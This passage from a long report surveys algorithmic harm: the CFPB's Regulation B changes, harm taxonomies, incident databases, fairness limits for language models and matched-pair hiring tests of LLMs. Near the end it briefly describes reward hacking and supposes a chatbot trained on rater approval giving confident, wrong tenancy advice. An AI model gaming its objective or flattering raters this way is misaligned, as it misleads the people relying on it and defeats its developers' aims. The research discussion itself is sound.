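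The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, published the change in April and put it into effect on July 21. It argues that the old rule went beyond the statute. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. At least two lawsuits seek to overturn some or all of the changes. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the second, which dates from October 29.

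The new rule still forbids a bank from scoring applicants by postal area alone in order to keep out Black borrowers, but it no longer forbids the same practice when the bank adopts it out of carelessness, even if the effect is the same.

An agency can't repeal a statute, however, and several legal routes remain open. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the change, notes that people can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015. Some state laws cover other loans. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, so private plaintiffs such as Mobley can continue their cases without the EEOC.

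The retreat will probably reduce the evidence that comes to light, even where the law hasn't changed. A regulator looking for disparate impact can request a lender's data and compare groups without waiting for a victim to come forward, but proving intent requires something like an incriminating email. Lenders also have less reason to test their models for unequal effects, since no federal credit examiner will ask for the results. They must still keep records and give rejected applicants a reason, but those individual explanations don't show how the lender treated everyone else.

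Private lawsuits can't fully replace this work, because people have to suspect a problem before they can sue. Experts say one reason for the small number of cases is that many job applicants don't know when employers use AI software, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting model for unequal effects, and that the model had penalised Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

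Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. A state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement "ineffective", though the city has since begun to issue fines, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

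## How the harms were sorted and counted

By 2022, there were hundreds of papers on algorithmic harm, more than a team designing a new product could easily read, and many used different words for the same harm. Researchers therefore compiled lists of harms, and other groups built databases of individual cases. These help people work out what could go wrong with a system, but they do not show how often it does.

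### Five classes of harm

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, drew their list from 172 works. They searched an index of computing literature for eight phrases, such as "algorithmic harm" and "data harm", and found 85 articles. They found 125 more works by following citations and searching other organisations' publications, then dropped 38 that were off topic or not available in full.

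Two researchers separately noted how each work described harm. The team then grouped the descriptions, merging labels such as "physical harm" and "physical injury". Where several terms overlapped, they generally kept the most common one. They went through the grouping three times, tested it with engineers, product managers and ethicists, and settled on five classes.

| Class of harm | Example |
|---|---|
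| Representational | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly pictures of Black women |
| Allocative | A recruitment tool ranks men's résumés above other applicants' |
| Quality-of-service | A voice assistant understands a user only if she changes the way she speaks |
| Interpersonal | A man uses a phone app to interfere with his former girlfriend's car |
| Societal | Automated accounts create a false impression of wide agreement to sway a vote |

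The literature already had fairly settled definitions for the first three classes. Shelby and colleagues assembled the last two from scattered work on subjects such as harassment, privacy and misinformation. They separate quality-of-service harm from allocative harm because a system that works badly for someone may only waste their time and annoy them. The speech recognition software that made more errors with Black speakers caused quality-of-service harm. If an employer uses the same software to assess video applications, its errors can also cause allocative harm by keeping an applicant from getting a job.

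Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between classes are loose. They put wrongful arrest under societal harms, as a harm to the legal system, although the person arrested suffers most. An earlier chart, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Unfairness By Algorithm*, gave loss of liberty its own class and marked each harm as illegal or merely unfair.

The list mixes harms people have experienced with harms researchers expect, which is a more serious problem for anyone using it as evidence. The voice assistant example comes from users describing their own experience, while the entry on artists' lost income quotes a warning that language models "may undermine the profitability" of creative work. Shelby and colleagues found that concern about harm often motivated research that did not study the harm itself.

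### Sorting by cause

An engineer can't work out how to fix a system just from knowing what kind of harm it does. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds photos of women until there are as many as there are of men, and the detector improves. The other is training a model to rate job candidates, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. The model rates women lower, so he also adds more women, but nothing changes, because the human raters had marked women down and the added ratings have the same bias.

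Suresh and Guttag traced such problems to six sources. Their revised version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, added a seventh, learning bias. Some of the examples below come from studies described earlier.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data describe a world that people don't want to reproduce | Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so accurate image results for "CEO" would show almost only men |
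| Representation bias | The data include too few examples of some group | About 2% of the photos in ImageNet, a standard training set, came from India, and a model trained on it was worse at recognising Indian bridegrooms |
| Measurement bias | A label or input is a poor proxy, or a worse one for some groups | Courts have records of arrests, not of crimes |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different ones | The same COMPAS score meant a lower risk for women than for men |
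| Learning bias | Choices made in training widen gaps in accuracy | A developer maximises overall accuracy at a small group's expense |
| Evaluation bias | The test cases don't resemble the people who will use the system | A face test set contains few dark-skinned women |
| Deployment bias | People use the output in ways the developers did not plan for | A judge reads more into a risk score than it can support |

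Researchers can sometimes test which source of bias is responsible. Blattner and Nelson tried giving minority applicants more weight to correct representation bias, and using separate models for different groups to correct aggregation bias. Neither made much difference, which pointed to a measurement problem in the contents of the credit files.

More accurate data can't remove historical bias. For example, someone has to decide whether image search results for chief executives should match the actual share who are women. Google decided they should not and began showing more women.

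The two ways of sorting are useful for different purposes. A list of causes helps an engineer choose a remedy, but Shelby and colleagues point out that lists of failures often do little to help people anticipate who will be hurt.

### Systems that do not work

Robodebt doesn't fit easily into Suresh and Guttag's framework, because nobody trained a model. Averaging people's income was an unreliable way to find overpayments. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that many harms happen for this simpler reason, that the product doesn't work. They complain that both critics and promoters of AI tend to assume it works.

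Auditors of hiring software typically check selection rates against the 80 percent guideline, but rarely check whether the software can identify good employees. A program that picked applicants at random would normally pass such an audit, given enough applicants.

Raji and colleagues think this changes the policy argument. Regulators have to weigh a working product's benefits against its harms, but a product that doesn't work has few benefits to weigh, so they can keep it off the market without first settling what fairness requires.

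To classify the failures, they started with more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository, a collection of AI incidents and controversies crowdsourced from people working in journalism. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted the failures into four groups:

- Impossible tasks, such as inferring from a person's face whether he is a criminal.
- Engineering failures, such as a faulty design or a missing safety feature.
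- Failures after release, for instance when conditions change or someone attacks the system.
- Communication failures, in which a company overstates what its product can do.

The 283 cases don't show what share of AI products fail, because Raji and colleagues selected only cases of failure. The cases also all predate the release of ChatGPT. Raji and colleagues concede that "works" is hard to define. The hospital cost score, for instance, worked as a forecast of spending but not as a way to find the sickest patients.

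### Incident databases

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that as of May 2026 only the European Union and California had AI-specific laws requiring companies to report harm done by AI, with New York to follow in 2027. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, so public databases rely mostly on news coverage.

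The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 and takes submissions from anyone. Its editors number each event and attach press reports about it. The numbering had reached 1697 by late September 2026, and a later entry, on the database's *Chatbot developers* page, is number 1783. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to gather news articles for its own monitor, which listed about 17,600 "incidents and hazards" in mid-September 2026. Its total is much larger partly because its definition is looser, and entries that month included a speech by China's minister of state security about the dangers of AI.

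Recent entries in the AI Incident Database mostly concern generative systems, which produce text, images or sound. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), an editor of the database divides the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 into ten groups. Seven groups, including those on scams, political fakes, sexual images and false legal citations, mainly involve generative systems and contain 117 entries, or 79 percent. The groups on public institutions and economic decisions, which are closest to the scoring and recognition systems that earlier researchers studied, together contain 13.

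Scoring systems have not necessarily become safer. Their harms can be harder to notice than a fake video of a politician, which is made to be seen, because a rejected loan applicant may never learn that software was involved.

Other researchers then classify the entries. For MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the reports on each incident in the AI Incident Database and rates 13 types of harm on a five-step scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". MIT says the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. One incident can count under several types, so adding up the categories would overstate the number of incidents. The scale also misses harms that build up over many events, such as the gradual loss of jobs.

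### Who and what gets into the record

The number of entries depends heavily on what reporters and editors look for. At least 15 of the 148 entries from mid-2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton says he noticed reports of fake election videos there and then worked back through the local press. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of frequency. Entry dates can also mislead, since the same batch includes Kimberlee Williams's 2021 wrongful arrest.

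Press attention can raise or lower the counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, but that journalists may stop covering incidents once they become routine. It suggests that underreporting is probably much the larger effect. *Whose Risks Count* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, cautions that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that US outlets' coverage of discrimination and toxic content from AI varied with their political leaning.

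Reporters also prefer sudden events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases and warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report. None of the incident records includes a child's own account.

Academic studies have a similar bias towards the data researchers can get. Florida's open-records law made ProPublica's COMPAS study possible, and North Carolina's voter records let researchers test the racial makeup of Facebook's advert audiences. The record therefore contains a great deal of evidence about race and sex in the United States, and much less about groups that official files don't identify or countries that release few files.

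The AI Incident Database's scope includes near-misses, but they seldom make the news. When child-protection screeners ignored faulty scores, researchers learned of it only because they had the agency's records. In aviation, by contrast, pilots and controllers can report a close call themselves.

### What the general list missed about disability

Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, tested the five-class list on a group that it had not been designed around. Earlier work on algorithmic harm, they note, had centred on race and gender. They screened 423 publications, kept 76, and found 175 instances of harm to disabled people. Most fitted Shelby and colleagues' categories, but three patterns did not:

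- Some users can't check the output. A blind person who relies on an app to describe a photo may have no way of knowing that the description is wrong.
- Institutions adopt assistive technology too early. Replacing a sign language interpreter with cheap automatic translation can meet a legal duty while leaving Deaf people worse off.
- Systems can reinforce the view of disability as a defect in a person that needs fixing, which many disability scholars and activists reject.

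Comparing error rates between groups would miss the first two. Suppose an app describes 5 percent of photos wrongly for blind and sighted users alike. A sighted user notices most of the mistakes, but a blind user may act on them, perhaps by greeting a stranger as a friend, so the same error rate does more harm to blind users.

Standard measures can also count the wrong errors. For example, Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers were found to have more trouble with missing punctuation in captions than with misspelled words, but word error rate doesn't reflect this difference.

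The review's coverage is uneven. About a third of its papers concern blind or visually impaired people, partly because researchers have written so much about software that interprets images. Allocative harms made up only 10 percent of the instances, but Wang and colleagues caution against treating their percentages as real-world frequencies. They chose papers that drew on users' experiences, and a user can describe an app that fails her more easily than a hiring program that silently rejected her.

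### From cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm occurs, and its details can show how. Counting cases doesn't give a rate of harm, however many there are, because the number of entries depends on how much people use a system, how often it harms them and how many of those harms people report, as Mengesha and colleagues explain.

Suppose a system makes 10 million decisions in a year and harms 20 people per million decisions, and the press reports a tenth of the cases. A database of press reports therefore gains 20 entries. The next year the system makes 20 million decisions and harms 15 people per million, and the press reports a fifth of the cases, so the database gains 60 entries. Entries have tripled and the number of people harmed has risen by half, from 200 to 300, but the rate of harm per decision has fallen by a quarter.

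Duplicate entries further distort the counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed repeats and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, the number of entries understated the number of harms. Its 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's own figures on users with suicidal thoughts.

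Mengesha and colleagues treat such counts as a minimum, which is correct only if the entries are true. Many are allegations, and an accusation like the one against Apple Card can enter a database long before a regulator examines it.

An estimate of how often chatbots respond badly in conversations about suicide or self-harm combined figures on chatbot use with OpenAI's data on how its models respond. US users had an estimated 4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose, but their share fell from 60 to 33 percent.

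These figures are rough. They assume every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT and apply results from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations to all conversations on the subject, which probably overstates how common bad responses are. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues' model gave only 59 percent weight to the conclusion that use had grown while the rate of harm had fallen.

Even a reliable rate of harm would leave out any harm the systems prevented. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis has to subtract prevented harm, but news reports are a poor source for measuring it. In the child-protection experiment *Better Together*, the benefit of the algorithmic tool appeared only when researchers compared cases handled with and without it. Nobody could identify a child whom the tool had kept safe, so newspapers had no incident to report.

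## Arguments over whether the findings carry over to general-purpose models

Most careful measurements of harm come from studies of scores and classifiers that do one job. Those measurements may or may not apply to a language model that does thousands of jobs, depending on how researchers obtained them and what caused the harm.

### What the older studies could take for granted

ProPublica could calculate a false positive rate for COMPAS because its reporters knew what the score was for, whom the county had scored, whom police later arrested and which scores counted as a flag. A company that releases a language model knows none of this for most of the ways customers will use it. Some of this information becomes available when the model is put to a specific use, such as screening job applications for an employer.

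| | COMPAS in Broward County | Language model at release | The same model screening job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict a new offence within two years | Almost anything a user types | Choose whom to interview |
| Population | People the county scored before trial | Anyone with access | The employer's applicants |
| Recorded outcome | A new arrest | None for most requests | Job performance, but only of people hired |
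| Threshold | A score of 5 or more | None | The employer's cut-off, if it sets one |

The recorded outcome is the hardest to recover because an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, which is the selective labels problem again.

Some fairness tests don't require data on outcomes. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes auditors who query a language model that a platform uses as a classifier. They compare how often each group gets the favourable answer, and call the model fair if the gap stays within a tolerance that the client sets. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) uses 3,000 real transcripts to test 18 language models that grade call-centre workers, measuring how often a grade flips when a detail such as the worker's identity changes. These methods can reveal unequal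 treatment, but not which workers deserved a good grade.

Fairness is easier to build into a general-purpose model when the user supplies past cases and marks the sensitive attribute, which someone typing a question into a chatbot does not do. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a general-purpose model that works on tables of data. For each training task, they picked a random column as the sensitive attribute and trained the model to hide it in its internal representation of each case. A bank can then give the model past cases with known outcomes, mark the gender column, and get predictions that depend less on gender. In tests on 132 new tasks, the method improved fairness by 32 to 75 percent over the strongest comparable model but reduced accuracy by 2 to 11 percent.

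Open-ended writing may have no right answer to compare a model's output with. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked each of six language models 30 times to create a character who is a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, 77 to 100 percent of the characters were women. Women hold 33 percent of those jobs and make up 49.8 percent of US residents. When a prompt gives only a job and a country, Zheng and colleagues prefer to compare the output with the resident population, because they think every resident has an equal claim to representation. They accept that someone simulating the actual workforce would need a different comparison.

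### The argument that formal fairness is out of reach

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that no general-purpose language model can be fair in the formal senses that researchers apply to scores. The theorems from the COMPAS dispute had already ruled out meeting several of these standards at once, and Anthis and colleagues think that meeting even one is intractable for a general-purpose model.

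Their first premise is that sensitive information is harder to remove from training text than from a table, where a lender can delete the gender column. If a story mentions that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting "Portugal" breaks the sentence, and replacing it with "a country" removes the hint that she went to Brazil. Language models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from Reddit posts that don't state them.

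Developers can't delete a sensitive attribute such as race from a language model, but this is only a small difference from older systems. The hospital cost score left out race and still disadvantaged Black patients, so deleting the attribute is a weak safeguard even when it is possible.

The second premise is that a general-purpose model serves too many populations and uses. It relies on *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021), which proves that no way of encoding applicants' data can guarantee equal approval rates between groups in every population, unless it permits only rules that give everyone the same answer. For example, suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than $40,000. In a town where half of each group earns more than that, approval rates are equal. In a town where 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other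 do, the same rule produces a 30-point gap.

Standards based on error rates depend on the task as well as the population. Even for a fixed population, no encoding can guarantee equal error rates on two different tasks while allowing accurate predictions on both, except in special cases such as equal base rates.

Different uses also call for different information. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Varying the race and sex of people in generated images suits a request for "a doctor", but in February 2024 Google's Gemini model wrongly did the same when users asked for images of historical European soldiers and politicians, nearly all of whom were white men.

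Some standards stop making sense when applied to general-purpose models. For example, researchers who study search engines ask whether websites get a fair share of visitors. A chatbot may use what it learned from those websites to explain how to roast coffee beans without sending them any visitors, so there is no traffic to divide fairly.

The third premise is that parts that are fair separately can be unfair in combination. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved this in *Fairness Under Composition* with an example of competing advertisers. Suppose an employer bids half the time to show a job advert to each of two equally qualified people. A seller of household goods bids for the first person 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, and always outbids the employer. The first person sees the job advert 10 percent of the time (half of the remaining 20 percent) and the second 40 percent, although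 the employer treated them identically.

Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to pick one advertiser at random before anyone bids. With even odds, each person would see the job advert 25 percent of the time. But this only works if someone controls the whole system. A chatbot that passes requests to a separate image generator may combine models that different teams adjusted for different purposes.

Combining parts often works better in practice than the theorem might suggest. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019) constructed a similar failure with four books in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, then studied a large commercial recommendation system. Fixing all of the system's parts separately was highly effective, though no single fix made the system fair.

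The premises make a strong case that no model can be guaranteed to be fair everywhere, but they don't show that a model must be unfair in any particular use, or how unfair it would be. COMPAS would fail the same standard, since a score with equal error rates in one county could have unequal ones in another. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically or measure how far a model could meet a fairness standard.

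Researchers also dispute how much fairness a designer can guarantee in advance. *Fair Representation* (2021) argues that an encoding can guarantee approximate fairness for unknown tasks. According to Lechner and colleagues, most earlier positive results like this assumed that the designer already had data on the relevant population, which the developer of a language model usually doesn't.

### Assigning duties instead of outcomes

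Raman and colleagues accept that nobody can specify a fair outcome for an unknown use, so they propose duties to gather and share information. Providers, the companies that make a model available, should study how their training decisions affect fairness and disclose which firms use the model. Deployers, the firms that build it into a product or process, should disclose what they use it for, which groups their users belong to and how the system personalises its answers. They should also test the system before and after launch.

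The proposal doesn't require providers to remove all bias, because that can make a model less useful. A model that can't produce racist language might not be able to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying homes. The proposal also doesn't require providers to disclose their training data, partly because researchers don't yet know how to interpret that information.

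These duties largely answer the objection for an employer with one task and a known set of applicants. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend testing models in specific contexts, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

Disclosing who uses a model would also help with the danger that the same people are wrongly rejected everywhere, which a study of one agency can't detect. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is one in 10 billion. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, all ten reject one qualified applicant in ten. Each employer's audit would show the same 10 percent error rate in both cases.

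The proposal works less well for a chatbot open to the public. The population is everyone who uses the chatbot, and one person may ask about a recipe and then about a divorce. Researchers could use a list of common uses to decide what to test, but the list wouldn't show what happened to the people who followed the chatbot's advice.

Dividing the duties also assumes that each company can see enough to carry out its share. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an employee who tells a company's support chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a response. The company ends up with a formal report about a passing complaint. Each component could have passed its own test, and typically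 no single company can observe all of them.

Raman and colleagues concede that researchers know little about how a provider's choices affect fairness in later uses, and the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) summarises earlier studies, which found no correlation between a model's original biases and its biases after further training for a task. But *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that when users adapt a model only by giving it instructions, the correlations are at least 0.94 for gender on a test of how models interpret pronouns.

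A provider's test of a model on one task may still be a poor guide to its behavior on another. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models in nine areas of use. Claude 4 showed less bias than a small Llama model on medical questions but more bias on court cases.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that a second model might one day check answers for fairness in context. Parziale and Palomba (2026), in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, built such a system, which revises unfair answers before the user sees them. In a preliminary test, its final answers met its criteria in all eight combinations of models. That is a limited success, since Anthis and colleagues warn that a checking model can reinforce its own blind spots.

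### Whether the known causes recur in language models

The hospital score went wrong because its developers trained it to predict cost as a proxy for health needs. Developers of language models also use a proxy when they train a model to give answers that human raters prefer. If a tenant asks whether she can withhold rent until her landlord fixes the boiler, a rater who doesn't know housing law may prefer a confident, sympathetic "yes" to a correct answer that depends on where she lives. A model trained on many such ratings could learn to give advice that gets tenants evicted. Obermeyer and colleagues could check the cost score against blood tests, but most questions to a chatbot have no comparable record to check the answers against.

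Credit scores are less accurate for people with little credit history. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) similarly reports that 16 language models acting as judges made inconsistent decisions that were more accurate for some groups than others. A closer parallel to a short credit history is a language with little written material online. Suppose a model summarises 95 percent of English cover letters correctly but only 75 percent of those in Amharic. Strong applicants would have the most to lose from the errors, as they do with inaccurate credit scores. Anthis and colleagues note that speakers of languages with little online text may also find it harder to improve a poor answer by rewording the request.

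Face datasets contained few dark-skinned women, and filters that select "quality" text for training language models can similarly exclude some people's writing more than others'. But a language model's output can differ from its training data because developers adjust its behaviour afterwards. About a third of chief executives in the US workforce are women, compared with at least 77 percent of those in language-model output.

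Adjustments can also hide a bias without removing it. Researchers found that numerical representations of words, learned from Google News articles, linked "computer programmer" with men and "homemaker" with women. They removed the dimension that separated "he" from "she", but later work showed that words with similar gender stereotypes still clustered together.

*Overreliance.* Doctors did little to correct the hospital score. With language models, the clearest counterpart is lawyers filing invented citations, which is common enough that the AI Incident Database's 2026 roundup gives these cases their own group. Unlike a risk score, which comes without an explanation, a language model can write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, which may make people less likely to check it.

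All four causes therefore have counterparts in general-purpose models, but the remedies are harder to apply. Obermeyer and colleagues could train a new model on a different label, whereas a firm that rents access to a language model often can't retrain it and has to rely on instructions. *Bias after Prompting* reports that none of the instruction-based methods it tested reduced bias consistently.

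### Past harms as a guide to future failures

Some researchers argue that cases like these are evidence of how AI fails in general. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, argued that developers can't avoid repeating failures they have never heard of. It cited the US database of aviation accidents as a model.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) applied the idea to research on AI accidents. They compared real cases with three of the five technical problems that Dario Amodei and five co-authors set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

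One problem is how a system can learn by trial and error without hurting anyone. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The car's operator had been looking at her phone, and managers rarely reviewed operators' behaviour, though they could have.

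Systems are also hard to train when checking their work against the real goal is too difficult or expensive. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law made patient records unavailable, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 doctors rewrote the lung cancer guidelines after a new drug proved highly effective against tumours with a particular mutation. Only four of the 55 patients in the trial results had lung cancer, and Watson did not change its recommendations based on those four cases.

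Raji and Dobbe conclude that the causes usually lay in how organisations and users handled a system, and only partly in its design. A few hand-picked cases can't establish that this is usual, though Robodebt and the wrongful arrests fit the pattern. Raji and Dobbe also left out *reward hacking*, the problem closest to the hospital score, in which a system does well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted.

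The hospital score is good evidence that organisations choose convenient proxies and can miss the consequences for years. It is weaker evidence about systems that act on their own, because the score could only rank patients by expected cost. A system that takes actions to reach a target may do so in ways that nobody considered.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that relying on past cases leads policymakers to neglect risks that have no precedent. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded during launch in 1986. Nine successes prove little about safety, because even if each launch had a 28 percent chance of disaster, nine in a row would still succeed about one time in 20.

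The example also supports the other side. Engineers had received safety warnings before the last launch, and the run of successes helped lead them to neglect those warnings. The record of past flights therefore held useful evidence besides whether the shuttle had come back. AI incident records contain few such warnings.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure. Developers can train a language model not to insult a group, but subtler biases in how it describes people remain and are harder to study. They quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, who said there "hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". The hospital study alone makes his claim hard to accept for scoring systems. For language models, a shortage of evidence could mean that harm is rare or that few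 people have had the access to measure it.

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view of unprecedented risks, arguing that an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from far more capable AI isn't meaningful because there are no past data to check it against. Casper and colleagues reply that ignorance can be a reason to delay limits on what developers may build, but not to delay rules that produce information, such as outside risk assessments and incident reports. Raman and colleagues ask for similar information.

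The two groups differ on which systems such rules should cover. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing power or cost, since the worst result of a badly drawn threshold is some unnecessary paperwork. But a threshold can also miss systems it should cover. Raman and colleagues point out that even simple models can discriminate severely when lenders or employers use them, and Robodebt's averaging needed almost no computing power. They accept that computing power may be a rough guide to catastrophic risks, but for the harms researchers have documented so far, they would consider how serious the decision is, how many people it affects and whether those people can avoid it.

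## Matched-pair tests of language models in hiring and lending

Matched-pair tests suit language models because researchers can run thousands of pairs without needing to know who would have done the job well or repaid the loan. So far, the results conflict even on which groups the models favour.

The early results were mixed. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) describes tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models available by early 2024. Given identical résumés, the models were 14 percent more likely overall to hire a woman than a man, yet most of them offered women slightly lower pay. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites an audit with more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave Black men lower scores but favoured Black women. These studies used different models, résumés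 and questions, so comparing them can't show why the results differed.

### Fourteen models and the same applicants

Gao and colleagues put the same question to 14 models. They took 6,006 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black one. The researchers gave each model one applicant at a time, along with the employer, job title, location and date of the advert, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

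GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. It treated both applicants the same in the other 22,628 pairs. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names, which is somewhat larger than the adjusted gap of 1.6 points for human employers.

None of the 13 later models clearly favoured white names. The table shows a selection.

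| Model | Released | Accepted only the white name | Accepted only the Black name | Race gap favours | Sex gap favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 953 | 443 | White names, 2.12 points | Men, 1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 381 | 527 | Black names, 0.61 points | Women, 1.85 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | Black names, 3.01 points | Women, 0.84 points |
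| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 428 | 467 | No clear gap | Women, 0.53 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 543 | 792 | Black names, 1.04 points | Women, 0.63 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 871 | 904 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 511 | 895 | Black names, 1.60 points | Women, 0.67 points |

Seven of the later models clearly favoured Black names. Two more favoured them by about 0.4 points, which could be chance because the researchers ran 14 tests. Four showed no clear gap. The test for sex used 48,048 pairs and 13 models. Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. Ten models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap.

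A gap of a given size matters more when the model accepts fewer applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 percent, so Black applicants still passed at about 98 percent of the white rate, well above the 80 percent guideline. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only 25 percent, so with a gap of 5.8 points between men and women, men passed at about 79 percent of the women's rate.

The evidence for a change between generations is weaker than the number of models suggests, because only one dates from before 2024. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to adjust their models first pushed the results past equality and later brought them closer to it. The results for OpenAI's three main models fit that explanation, but the study didn't test it. Size may also matter, since the smaller Llama model had a large gap and the bigger one had no clear gap.

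Names may affect individual applicants even when the gap between groups is small. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7 percent, but these split almost evenly between the groups. Particular names may have mattered, or the model may have been inconsistent. To tell which, researchers need to measure the *noise floor*, how often a model changes its answer when they run the same input again. Gao and colleagues used a setting meant to make answers repeatable but did not report repeat runs. Noise would not favour either group on average, but it can make a name appear to have changed an answer when it had no effect.

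GPT-oss-120b accepted 13 percent of applicants in the race test and 45 percent in the sex test, although the researchers built both sets of applicants in much the same way. They don't explain the difference, but it suggests that something besides the applicants affected the model's answers.

These tests do not show how a complete hiring product, such as the software at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, behaves. A product may add its own instructions, filters and cut-offs, and a recruiter may overrule it.

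### Three ways to ask the same question

Gao and colleagues asked models for a yes or no about one applicant at a time. Martin Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid suggested that a different format could reverse the result. In his tests, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one by one, but disadvantaged some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 invented profiles from each field and presented each profile under 40 names, which signalled that the person was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and male or female. Five models that were current in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered in three formats:

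- a rating from 1 to 5 for one application
- a yes-or-no decision on one application
- a ranking of four applications, with ties allowed

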